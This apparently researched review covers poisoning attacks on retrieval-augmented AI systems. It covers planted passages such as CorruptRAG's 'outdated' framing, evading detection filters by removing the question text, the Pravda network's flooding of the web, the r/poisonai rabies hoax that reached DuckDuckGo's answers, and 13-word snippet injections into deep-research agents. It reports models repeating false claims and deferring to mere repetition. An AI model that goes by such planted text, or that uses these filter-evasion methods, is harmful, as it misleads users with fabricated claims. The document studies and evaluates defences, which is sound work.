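RobustRAG counts answers mechanically, whereas other designs rely on the model to resolve conflicts between passages. Korn compared four designs on 921 questions from Natural Questions, using GPT-5-mini in each. For every question, the top ten search results included an unpoisoned passage with the right answer. The attack was one planted passage of the more fluent CorruptRAG type.

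In the plain design, the model reads ten passages together and answers. In the agent design, it can search repeatedly, change its search terms and look up particular documents. The debate design, based on an earlier system called MADAM-RAG, gives ten copies of the model one passage each, has them debate over several rounds, and has another copy write the final answer. In the recursive design, the model writes code to search and compare passages in a much larger collection, which contains every passage from every article that looks relevant.

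| Design | Passages available | Correct without an attack | Attack success | Incorrect answers under attack, out of 921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 92.0% | 81.9% | 668 |
| Agent | 10 per search | 92.4% | 43.8% | 270 |
| Debate | 10, one per debater | 56.6% | 45.5% | 14 |
| Recursive | about 2,600 | 91.5% | 24.4% | 269 |

The attack success column covers only the questions that each design answered correctly without an attack. The recursive design is clearly the safest by that measure, but it also had about 2,600 passages besides the planted one, while the plain design had nine. Korn could not determine how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from the extra unpoisoned text. The recursive design was also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for the plain design.

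The agent looks better in the last column, where it gave nearly the same number of incorrect answers as the recursive design. The other successful attacks on it must have produced hedged or incomplete answers, which showed the user the false claim without endorsing it. Which column matters more depends on what a user does with a hedged answer.

Hedging explains most of the debate design's results. Under attack, the design hedged on 52% of questions and gave no definite answer on another 19%. It also appeared to notice the conflict more often than the other designs. A model acting as judge labelled 21.6% of its answers as correct and explicit about the contradiction. This is probably an overestimate, because the judge was right only about half the time when it used that label, and also gave it to 17% of the debate answers when there was no attack.

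The debate's design may explain why it so often failed to settle the conflicts it found. Each debater sees only its own passage and the others' answers, so more rounds add little new evidence about who is right. The model that writes the final answer gets a transcript of the disagreement but no rule for resolving it, whereas RobustRAG would at least count the answers on each side. Even with no attack, the debate ended without a definite answer on 41.4% of questions, perhaps because many passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Korn cautions that this version differs from the original MADAM-RAG and performs much worse, so the result may reflect the implementation more than the idea.

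The debate had one advantage, which was that calling the right answer outdated gave the attacker no measurable benefit. Korn compared CorruptRAG passages, which make that claim, with ordinary false passages that state the same wrong answer without it. On questions where both types of passage reached the model, the CorruptRAG passages were more successful by 32 percentage points against the plain design, 30 against the agent and 8 against the recursive design, but there was no measurable difference against the debate. A debater with only one passage has no other sources for that passage to discredit, which supports RobustRAG's approach of keeping passages apart.

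The agent resisted ordinary mistakes better than deliberate corruption. When an ordinary false passage reached it, the agent adopted the false answer on 15% of the questions it could otherwise answer, compared with 49% for the plain design. Searching for further sources works well against an isolated error, but it was less effective against a passage that explained in advance why other sources would disagree. That attack succeeded 44% of the time. The agent repeated some of the attack's wording, such as "outdated", in 63% of its incorrect answers, while the plain design did so in 34%.

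### Filters that look for the wrong thing

A system can also try to remove planted passages before the model reads them. Researchers have reported excellent results for many such filters, but Kumar and Sahaym found a weakness in the tests. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. Genuine pages rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can do well by looking only for the question.

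Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations and found that at least eight used planted passages of this type. Another five used passages with a different giveaway, such as an unusual length or a repeated block of text. For six, the published information wasn't enough to tell. For comparison, Kumar and Sahaym built a detector that did little more than check whether a passage contained the question. On Natural Questions, it caught every planted passage and wrongly rejected only 2.5% of the genuine ones.

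They then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and left the rest unchanged. The retriever still found 93% of them. RAGuard, a filter that checks for sudden changes in how predictable the text is and for unusual similarity to the question, missed 19.1% of the planted passages before the deletion and 76.3% after it. Its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%, so it missed more because it had relied on the question text to detect them, not because it was flagging fewer passages of every kind.

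The deletion barely affected TrustRAG, which looks for clusters of very similar passages. Given five honest and five planted passages per question, its released software removed 99.6% of the planted ones before the deletion and 98.0% after it, along with about 12% of the honest ones. But this filter depends on another feature of PoisonedRAG, its use of five similar passages for each question. An attack like CorruptRAG, which plants only one passage, creates no such cluster.

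The filter closest to ordinary cross-checking, from a system called ReliabilityRAG, looks for contradictions between passages and keeps the largest set that agree with each other. Kumar and Sahaym's own version of it missed 93.5% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions and rejected 45.8% of the genuine ones. This is probably because five planted passages with the same false answer can form the largest consistent set among ten, so the filter throws out the genuine passages that contradict them.

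Rejections of clean passages are easy to overlook, because 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-positive rate at the setting the filter would use in practice. A low miss rate means little without that figure, because a filter could miss no poisoned passages by rejecting every passage.

### Why a good ranking can hide a useless threshold

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random planted passage a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. But a filter in use has to compare each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose honest passages score 0.1, planted ones score 0.9, and the filter blocks anything above 0.5. If an attacker rewrites the planted passages so that they score 0.3, the AUROC is still a perfect 1 because they still rank above all the honest ones, but the filter no longer blocks any of them.

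Kumar and Sahaym's own trained detector had a similar problem. In a collection of medical abstracts, the planted passages were much shorter than the genuine ones, and the detector had learned to flag short passages. When the researchers padded the planted passages to a normal length with scrambled words, the AUROC was still 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of them at the existing threshold, up from zero.

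Lowering the threshold to allow a 5% false-positive rate would have repaired much of the damage, bringing the miss rate down to 32%. But the operator would first have to notice the problem, which is not detectable from a high AUROC. RAGuard's failure was harder to repair because its ranking had deteriorated too, with its AUROC falling from 0.953 to 0.758. With its threshold reset to a 5% false-positive rate, it would have missed about 80% of the planted passages.

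The experiments were small, with 40 test questions per collection, and most of the filters were the researchers' own reimplementations. The exact rates could differ in a larger system. The deletion test is still hard to dismiss, because the false claims were exactly the same before and after it.

### TRIS and RAGSentinel

Two recent defences can be judged the same way, by whether they work when planted passages lack the giveaway and by how many legitimate passages they reject.

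Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks. The first groups the retrieved passages by similarity, using a different model from the retriever's, and keeps the largest group. The second discards passages whose opening closely copies the question. The third has a language model answer the question without the passages, then discards any that strongly contradict its answer. By default, the system uses the third check only when the first two disagree.

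With 50 retrieved passages per question, five of them planted, TRIS reduced attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. But these planted passages repeated the question, which is what the second check detects. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested an attacker who paraphrased the question, that check caught almost nothing. On Natural Questions, this attack succeeded 32% of the time without the language model's check and 15% with it, and the model's check took 16 to 19 seconds per question. The 15% rate is a better guide than the 3% to how TRIS would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

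Kumar and Sahaym list TRIS as one of only three evaluations that included a test with the exact question removed from the planted passages, but note that it gives no false-positive rate. TRIS does seem to reject useful passages. On HotpotQA, its accuracy under attack was still 16 points below an undefended system's accuracy with no attack, and its developers attribute this to the language model's check discarding evidence needed to answer the question.

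That check also has a gap that matters for single-passage attacks, because it keeps a passage that contradicts the model's belief if there is evidence of a legitimate update. Without this exception, the system could never correct an outdated belief. But CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG passages are written to look like legitimate updates. The tests of TRIS used PoisonedRAG passages, which only assert the false answer, so they don't show whether the check can distinguish a real update from an invented one.

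Quan and colleagues propose RAGSentinel, a defence that compares how passages affect a second model. It records the model's internal state after the question alone, and again after the question with each passage, to measure the change each passage causes. It then subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. To find the centre of what remains, it uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. A minority of odd passages cannot move this point far. The system keeps at most half the passages, choosing those closest to the centre and to their neighbours.

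With one planted passage among ten, attacks on RAGSentinel succeeded 3% to 11% of the time across three small models, three question sets and three types of attack. Attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 3% to 40% of the time in the same tests. The loss in accuracy from using RAGSentinel varied. On MS-MARCO with no attack, it matched ordinary retrieval when the model was Mistral-7B, but with Llama-3.1-8B it got 72% of answers right, compared with 86% for ordinary retrieval.

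Quan and colleagues describe their filter as certifiable, but its guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. It assumes that most passages are genuine, that the genuine passages have similar effects on the second model, and that every planted passage has a clearly different effect. The last assumption depends partly on what the attacker writes, whereas RobustRAG's proof covers any planted text.

The evaluation measures how often the filter rejects legitimate passages, and it includes attackers who know how the filter works but can't access the second model. Those attackers did only slightly better, reaching 11% on HotpotQA. However, the main tests don't include PoisonedRAG passages with the question removed. This omission is significant because the filter measures how a passage changes the model's reading of the question, and a passage that repeats the question might stand out for that reason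 alone.

RAGSentinel also fails when there are too many planted passages. With up to two planted passages among ten, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time. With four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one, and with five, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31%.

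## The Pravda network: flooding the web with copies of a claim

The Pravda network is a real campaign on the open web, unlike the experiments on PoisonedRAG and its successors, in which researchers planted the false passages themselves. The network, which is unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper Pravda, consists of automated websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. One claim can appear on many of its sites at once, which looks like agreement between sources. Researchers disagree about how much this affects AI systems. In the two best-known audits, chatbots repeated false claims in 34% and 5% of their answers.

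### What the network publishes

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. A year later, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that the network had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted 182 domains and subdomains but only 97 distinct sites, because several addresses often lead to the same site.

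The sites publish only copied material. Software takes articles from Russian media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them and posts them across the network. The translations are crude. For example, the BRICS group of countries often appears as "BRIKS", which follows the Russian spelling.

NewsGuard's figure of 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024 is a projection. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours in early 2025, then scaled the average up to 97 sites and a full year. The Serbian-language site published more than half of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so the average depends heavily on which sites were chosen. The real figure may well be higher, because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

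Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and scrolling often fails.

### The grooming hypothesis

The American Sunlight Project inferred from the network's huge output and almost total lack of readers that the intended audience was probably automated. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing a narrative in bulk so that large language models (LLMs) will reproduce it. It also suggested two other motives, and all three could be true at once. The network might be saturating the web so that people and secondary sources such as Wikipedia pick up its material, or it might be exploiting the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more after seeing it several times.

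The evidence of intent is circumstantial. A contractor paid per article would also produce millions of pages that nobody reads. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

The evidence for other Russian projects is more direct. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that promoting Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) summarised the news site t-online's analysis of secret documents from an organisation working for the Kremlin. According to the documents, the organisation is building a fake German-language Wikipedia, with more than 200,000 pages so far, so that services like ChatGPT will draw on it.

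Grooming could work through live search, where an operator can block the network's sites, or through training data, where blocking them after training is too late.

### Are the articles in training data?

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched for Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release, but DFRLab predicts that it "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on Russian foreign policy.

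DFRLab's tests support a more cautious conclusion. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chat training, the opening sentence of a known article to see whether it would reproduce the rest word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so they had to use older propaganda. The model reproduced almost verbatim an RT article about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But they could not get it to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, an outlet of the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the outlet's pages. Meta filters its training data and removes duplicates, which may explain the difference.

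Web design also affected what Common Crawl archived. Many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so it archived empty pages.

Reciting an article also shows only that the model learned the text. It may have learned ten articles debunking that one too, and a user's question could bring out either. DFRLab cites the experiment in which 250 documents compromised a model, but that experiment planted a backdoor. No honest documents contradicted the backdoor, whereas some usually contradict a false claim about Ukraine. It is still unknown whether any model has absorbed the Pravda articles and whether that changes its answers.

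### Why two audits disagree

Most of the evidence comes from asking chatbots about the network's claims. This mainly tests live search, although a false answer without a citation could also come from training data.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: a neutral question ("innocent"), a request for details worded as if the claim were true ("leading"), and an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation ("malign"), sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no useful answer in the rest.

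Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported the false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
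| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeat the claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that link to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two studies found fairly similar rates of links to the network, but they differed widely in how often chatbots went along with the claim. Much of that difference probably comes from the wording of the prompts. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained the ban, although it never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer on whether he had banned it. NewsGuard's question was leading because it assumed the ban had happened, and two-thirds of its prompts either assumed the claim or tried to elicit it.

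People do ask leading questions, so these prompts are worth testing, but their results should be reported separately. NewsGuard's total combines them with the results for innocent prompts. Of 450 answers, 150 to innocent prompts and 300 to the others, 151 repeated a false claim. That total is compatible with almost any failure rate on innocent prompts. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme.

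Differences in scoring add to the gap. In the second study, 30 answers cited a Pravda site without supporting the claim, and about a third of those presented the site's story as one side of "conflicting reports". NewsGuard might have counted some of these as misinformation. A test by the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, which the Czech news site Volný describes, found a similar pattern. On seven questions about well-known Russian narratives, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok never openly endorsed the propaganda, but in 5% to 19% of cases they presented facts as a clash of viewpoints. Flooding the web with copies of a claim can therefore partly succeed by making a settled question look disputed.

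NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes NewsGuard's product FAILSafe, which supplies AI companies with debunked claims and lists of propaganda sites to exclude. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, is the company's editor for AI and foreign influence. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but they are a good reason to want the prompts published.

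The second study's weakness is its small size. Its 416 answers come from only 13 questions, and three of the four chatbots changed their verdict between repeats just 3% to 4% of the time. The repeats add little, so the evidence is closer to 52 observations, one for each pairing of chatbot and question. There were also large differences between chatbots that the averages don't show. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited the network, and those 28 made up 27% of its own answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site, so most of the false answers in the study have no visible link to the network.

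### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids. Three of their questions concerned famous claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers to these questions cited the network. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, and 14 of 160 answers cited it. Another five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, for example by asking whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of 160 answers cited it.

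They conclude that the problem is a shortage of reliable information, not successful grooming. If grooming had worked, they argue, the citations would appear across all kinds of questions. They add that the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected topics.

The results show that the network has not displaced good reporting on well-covered subjects. But the two explanations are compatible, because a flood of copies should first affect the subjects with the least other coverage. A network that copies everything will also fill many of these gaps without targeting them.

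Liars can exploit an existing void or create one by inventing a subject. Sadeghi describes how Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen and reported in January 2025 that a Russian strike had killed him. Nobody had written an accurate article about him, and several chatbots repeated the story. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists had covered extensively, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. Voids also vary by language. According to Sadeghi, tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots particularly prone to citing Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

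Comparing the retrieved passages doesn't help in a data void, because they all agree. Noticing who has not reported the story might help. One of the study's questions was whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in Sumy. If it had, every large news agency would have covered it, so their silence is strong evidence against the claim. Silence is weaker evidence about smaller matters, such as whether a minor official bought a villa. A system that reads only the passages it has retrieved can't take missing coverage into account. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines attach warnings to queries with few reliable results and pass those warnings on to chatbots.

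Blocking the network's sites is easier but less effective. NewsGuard's May 2025 audit found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda pages but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda sites instead. Copy detection of the kind Google's researchers tried on bookshops could reduce a hundred Pravda pages to the one article they came from, but in a data void that article may still be the only one available.

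### Newer audits

Results from 2026 vary as widely as the earlier ones, mostly because the studies measure different things. The result closest to the original question comes from an analysis of the German Pravda site by the broadcaster NDR. Volný reports that the site had published over 800,000 articles in three years and that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. Chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries, which is close to the 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found, though the test was very small. The site also seems to have slowed down, from an average of about 730 articles a day over the three years to 100 a day in June 2026.

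One of the Telegram channels NDR names is the "Lame Duck". Şimşek (2026), in *Russia’s AI disinformation campaign linked to Israel-based think tank*, reports that OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts for several channels, including one called Lahme Ente (German for "lame duck"). If this is the same channel, ChatGPT wrote some of the text that the network offers to chatbots.

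The British think tank Demos tested five companies' models on claims from a different outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of its articles and put them to the models in English, French and German, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). The models treated the material favourably or as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected or debunked the claims in 52%. In another 30.9%, they discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. The rates may not apply to current chatbots, because the tests included small and older models such as GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI says it has retired and which ran only through its developer interface.

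*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, reports a more alarming result, with major AI platforms citing propaganda aligned with US adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. Such propaganda is a far broader category than one network's false claims, and an answer can cite state media to report a government's position without endorsing it. Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots directly for content from outlets under EU sanctions. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*, most supplied it and only Meta AI refused. That test measures compliance with sanctions and is weak evidence of what ordinary users see.

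The American Sunlight Project has tried to estimate what they do see. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* arrives at 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine per month in the EU, in four steps:

1. Multiply each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, and count one visit per person per month.
2. Multiply by Ukraine's share of searches, estimated from Google Trends.
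3. Multiply by the average number of prompts in a chatbot visit.
4. Multiply by 18%, the share of answers about the war that were Russian-influenced according to Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, a study of how chatbots surface Russian state media.

The project calls the result a conservative baseline, mainly because people who get news from chatbots surely do so more than once a month. Other steps could make the estimate too high. Google Trends shows how popular a topic is relative to the others in the comparison, so Ukraine's share depends on which topics the researchers included, and a short list would inflate it. The final step matters even more. The first three imply about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. If 5% of them supported a false claim, as in the study by Alyukov and colleagues, the total would be 140,000. If we count only answers that used a Pravda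 link to support a false claim, which were 4 out of 416 in that study, the total would be about 27,000. The estimate gives a rough sense of scale, but it isn't a minimum, and it isn't specific to the Pravda network.

### Why copies can outweigh a better source

Flooding would be pointless if models trusted the most credible source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether they do, using 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each model was given two tables about an invented person, place or organisation that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had to choose which version was right. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much this shifted the model's probabilities. Because the subjects and sources were all invented, the models could not rely on what they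 had learned in training.

When sources were named, 11 of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both private individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked highest overall. This preference is desirable against anonymous posts.

It did not survive repetition. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a claim from social media, and presented the social media side in three ways:

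| Social media side | Average shift, in percentage points | Side the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 | Government |

The models responded mostly to seeing the text twice and barely to how many users it came from. A careful reader would instead give weight to a second user, who might add evidence, and none to a second copy from the same user. The apparent majority effect was largely an effect of repetition, so a campaign that copies articles automatically would not even need to disguise the copies as separate sources.

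In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, by contrast, Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets named and not to plain repetition. How much plain repetition matters may depend on the task, since Llama 3.2 had to accept or reject a single claim, while the models Schuster and colleagues tested had to choose between two. Schuster and colleagues also used older models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and did not let them reason step by step before answering.

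Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same probabilities when one of the conflicting tables appeared twice as the original model gave when each table appeared once. They also penalised changes in its answers to conflicts without repetition, so that it would keep its existing preferences between sources.

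When the choice was between a government source and a table with no source, this training and a prompt to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the choice was between government and social media, the effect fell by 78.3%. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to types of source it had not included.

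The training could also make the model discount some real evidence. Afterward, the model reacted less to two identical tables from two different users, who might have checked the fact separately. The repeated tables were exact copies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would work on articles that software has translated or reworded, as the Pravda network's articles often are.

It also preserves the model's preference for official sources, which offers little protection when a false claim comes from a state. Volný describes a journalist at the Estonian newspaper Postimees who asked ChatGPT why Aivo Peterson faced a treason charge in Estonia. ChatGPT repeatedly cited TASS, the Russian state news agency whose articles the Pravda network copies.

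## The rabies hoax and deep-research agents: one editable page as a source

In June 2026, members of a Reddit group got a false story that US President Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI answers of two search engines, DuckDuckGo and Brave. They published only a tiny fraction of what the Pravda network does, and the main source for DuckDuckGo's answer was a single article on a fake local news site. A study published that year suggests this was not an isolated case. It found that a sentence added to one popular page can also get into the reports of AI agents that run many searches before they answer.

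### How the hoax spread

The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd claims, hoping AI systems will repeat them. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the group started in January and had 45,000 subscribers. Its favourite false claim was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies on 5 June. Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* reports that members wrote dozens of posts treating the death as real and criticised AI models that correctly labelled it false.

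AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* quotes another post, which claimed that Trump died on 7 June from Vance's bite. According to the post, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told him that it would give him superpowers. The post also gave Vance's year of birth as 2001 and his age as 205.

WKNA49, a website that imitates a local broadcaster, then published the story as news. Gândul reports that several of the site's articles take jokes directly from the Reddit group, and Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes the site as apparently run largely by AI. Perhaps nobody planned this step. If software collected the Reddit posts and rewrote them as news, one automated system had already treated the hoax as fact before it reached the search engines.

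DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes an answer above the ordinary search results, then repeated the story. For the leading query "when did trump die of rabies", it gave the date as 7 June and cited two pages. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) identifies them as the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which didn't mention Trump. Brave's AI assistant also repeated the story, while Google's AI search reportedly called it fiction.

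### Two citations with one origin

Neither news source added any evidence for the story. WKNA49, a fake local news site, had copied it from Reddit, and the ABC report showed only that people can die of rabies. But a user who glanced at the citations would have seen what looked like a local station and a national network in agreement.

Laundering a claim, by repeating it on a second site to hide where it came from, gets around defences that judge a page by its address. A filter that blocked Reddit would have removed the original posts and kept the WKNA49 article. Reports about the hoax also repeated part of it. Tom's Guide took the site for "an official news channel", and OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, also mentions a news channel that spread the story.

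Reading more results for the same query might not have helped. Before June, nobody had a reason to write that Trump did not have rabies, so a search for "Trump" and "rabies" would mostly find pages that told the story. This was a data void, even though Trump is one of the most closely covered people in the world. A better check would have been to test a consequence of the story. If Trump had died on 7 June, there would be no reports of anything he did on 8 June. A search for his recent activities would have found many such reports, written by reporters who had never heard of the hoax.

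The model could also have rejected the story as absurd, since it involved a vice president's bite giving someone superpowers. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the outside models that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 3 and GPT-5.4 nano. These are small models, which makes sense for a free feature that has to answer quickly, but a stronger model might have rejected the story.

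### Repair after exposure

News outlets reported the false answer on 25 June, 18 days after Trump's supposed death, though the answer may have been online for only part of that time. DuckDuckGo admitted that the hoax had fooled it. According to Gândul's report of 26 June, the company then fixed the result and promised to update Search Assist to make such campaigns less likely to affect its answers.

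Brave was more relaxed in its reply. It said that search engines and AI systems are not oracles of truth and that users should check the sources. It added that results may reflect fabricated articles until the context becomes clear enough. Checking the sources would have helped with the ABC report, but less with WKNA49, which had fooled a journalist.

DuckDuckGo's immediate repair wasn't really self-correction, because people fixed one answer after reporters pointed it out. Brave described something closer: the search engine finds new articles about the hoax, and the AI's answer changes without anyone editing it. But this still depends on someone noticing the false answer and publishing a correction that the same query will find. The search engine then has to index the correction and rank it highly, and the model has to use it instead of the original story.

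The press covered the false answer quickly because the death of a president is news. After the technology site Futurism reported it, Gizmodo and Jezebel followed on 25 June, and Tom's Guide and Gândul on 26 June. Much of this coverage relied on Futurism's report, so the correction also spread largely by copying. A system that corrected its answer because more pages now called the story a hoax would be using a method no better than before.

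Google had a similar failure in August, when its search results falsely reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had died. Vandals had edited his Wikipedia page, and according to OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026), the error lasted until Google and Wikipedia intervened. Recognising a Reddit joke as fiction does not protect a system from false claims in sources it normally treats as reliable.

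Most false claims are too minor for anyone to correct. In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain claimed on his own website that he was extremely good at eating hot dogs. According to his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools repeated this to users. Despite that title, the claim probably reached them through live search, since the page was too new to have been in much training data. No reporter would have investigated the claim, so it might have stood indefinitely if Germain hadn't revealed the trick.

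He also found more serious cases, which he described in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Some AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online, and some financial advice came from sponsored content.

Quick summaries may be an especially weak form of AI search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which chatbots handled false narratives better than ordinary search engines, while AI summaries did worse. That might suggest that an agent that searches more thoroughly would be even safer.

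### Why many searches find the same pages

Deep-research agents do search more thoroughly. They divide a question into parts, run many web searches, and write a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, examined three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and found that the agents' searches kept returning the same few pages, many of which the public can add to.

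The agents vary the wording of their searches, but all the searches for one question are about the same topic. In this study they also went through the same search service, which tends to rank the same popular threads highly however the query is phrased. Thirty such searches are therefore far from thirty independent samples of the web.

Zhang and colleagues measure this with a page's recurrence, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it:

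recurrence = number of questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ number of questions on the topic

For example, the researchers asked in 11 different ways whether a Roomba or a Dyson vacuum cleaner was better. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video every time, so the video's recurrence was 1. An attacker who could add text to a page like that would not need to guess how anyone would phrase the question. Recurrence measures only how widely an agent retrieves a page, though, and the agent may still ignore what it retrieves.

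The full test had 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, cryptocurrency and how to cancel a subscription. User-generated content, meaning text that members of the public can add to a site, made up 17% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 19% of STORM's and 23% of OmniThink's. For each system, more than half of this content came from Reddit. These shares would probably be lower for questions in general, because the researchers chose topics on which people often want other users' advice.

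For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for more than one question. The number of these pages varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 for questions about cancelling Comcast's internet service but only one for weight-loss supplements, where health authorities' websites seem to dominate the results.

The agents also shared many of these pages. Co-STORM had 54 recurring user-generated pages, and 37 of them recurred for STORM too. Someone comparing reports from two agents may therefore be reading two summaries of the same Reddit thread.

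### What 13 added words can do

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack without posting anything online. Their software intercepted each agent's search results and, if they included a chosen page, added text promoting an invented product, restaurant or service. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged.

In the main test, the software added about 13 words to the search snippet, the short extract that comes with each result. Reddit blocks these agents from downloading its pages, so they normally see only the snippet. In a second test, the researchers obtained full threads from an archive and added about 130 words to the end of each page they altered, up to three per topic.

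| Agent | Altered text | Altered page returned | Report names the invented item, when the page is returned | Report names it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | Snippet, one page | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | Snippet, one page | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | Snippet, one page | 57% | 38% | 22% |
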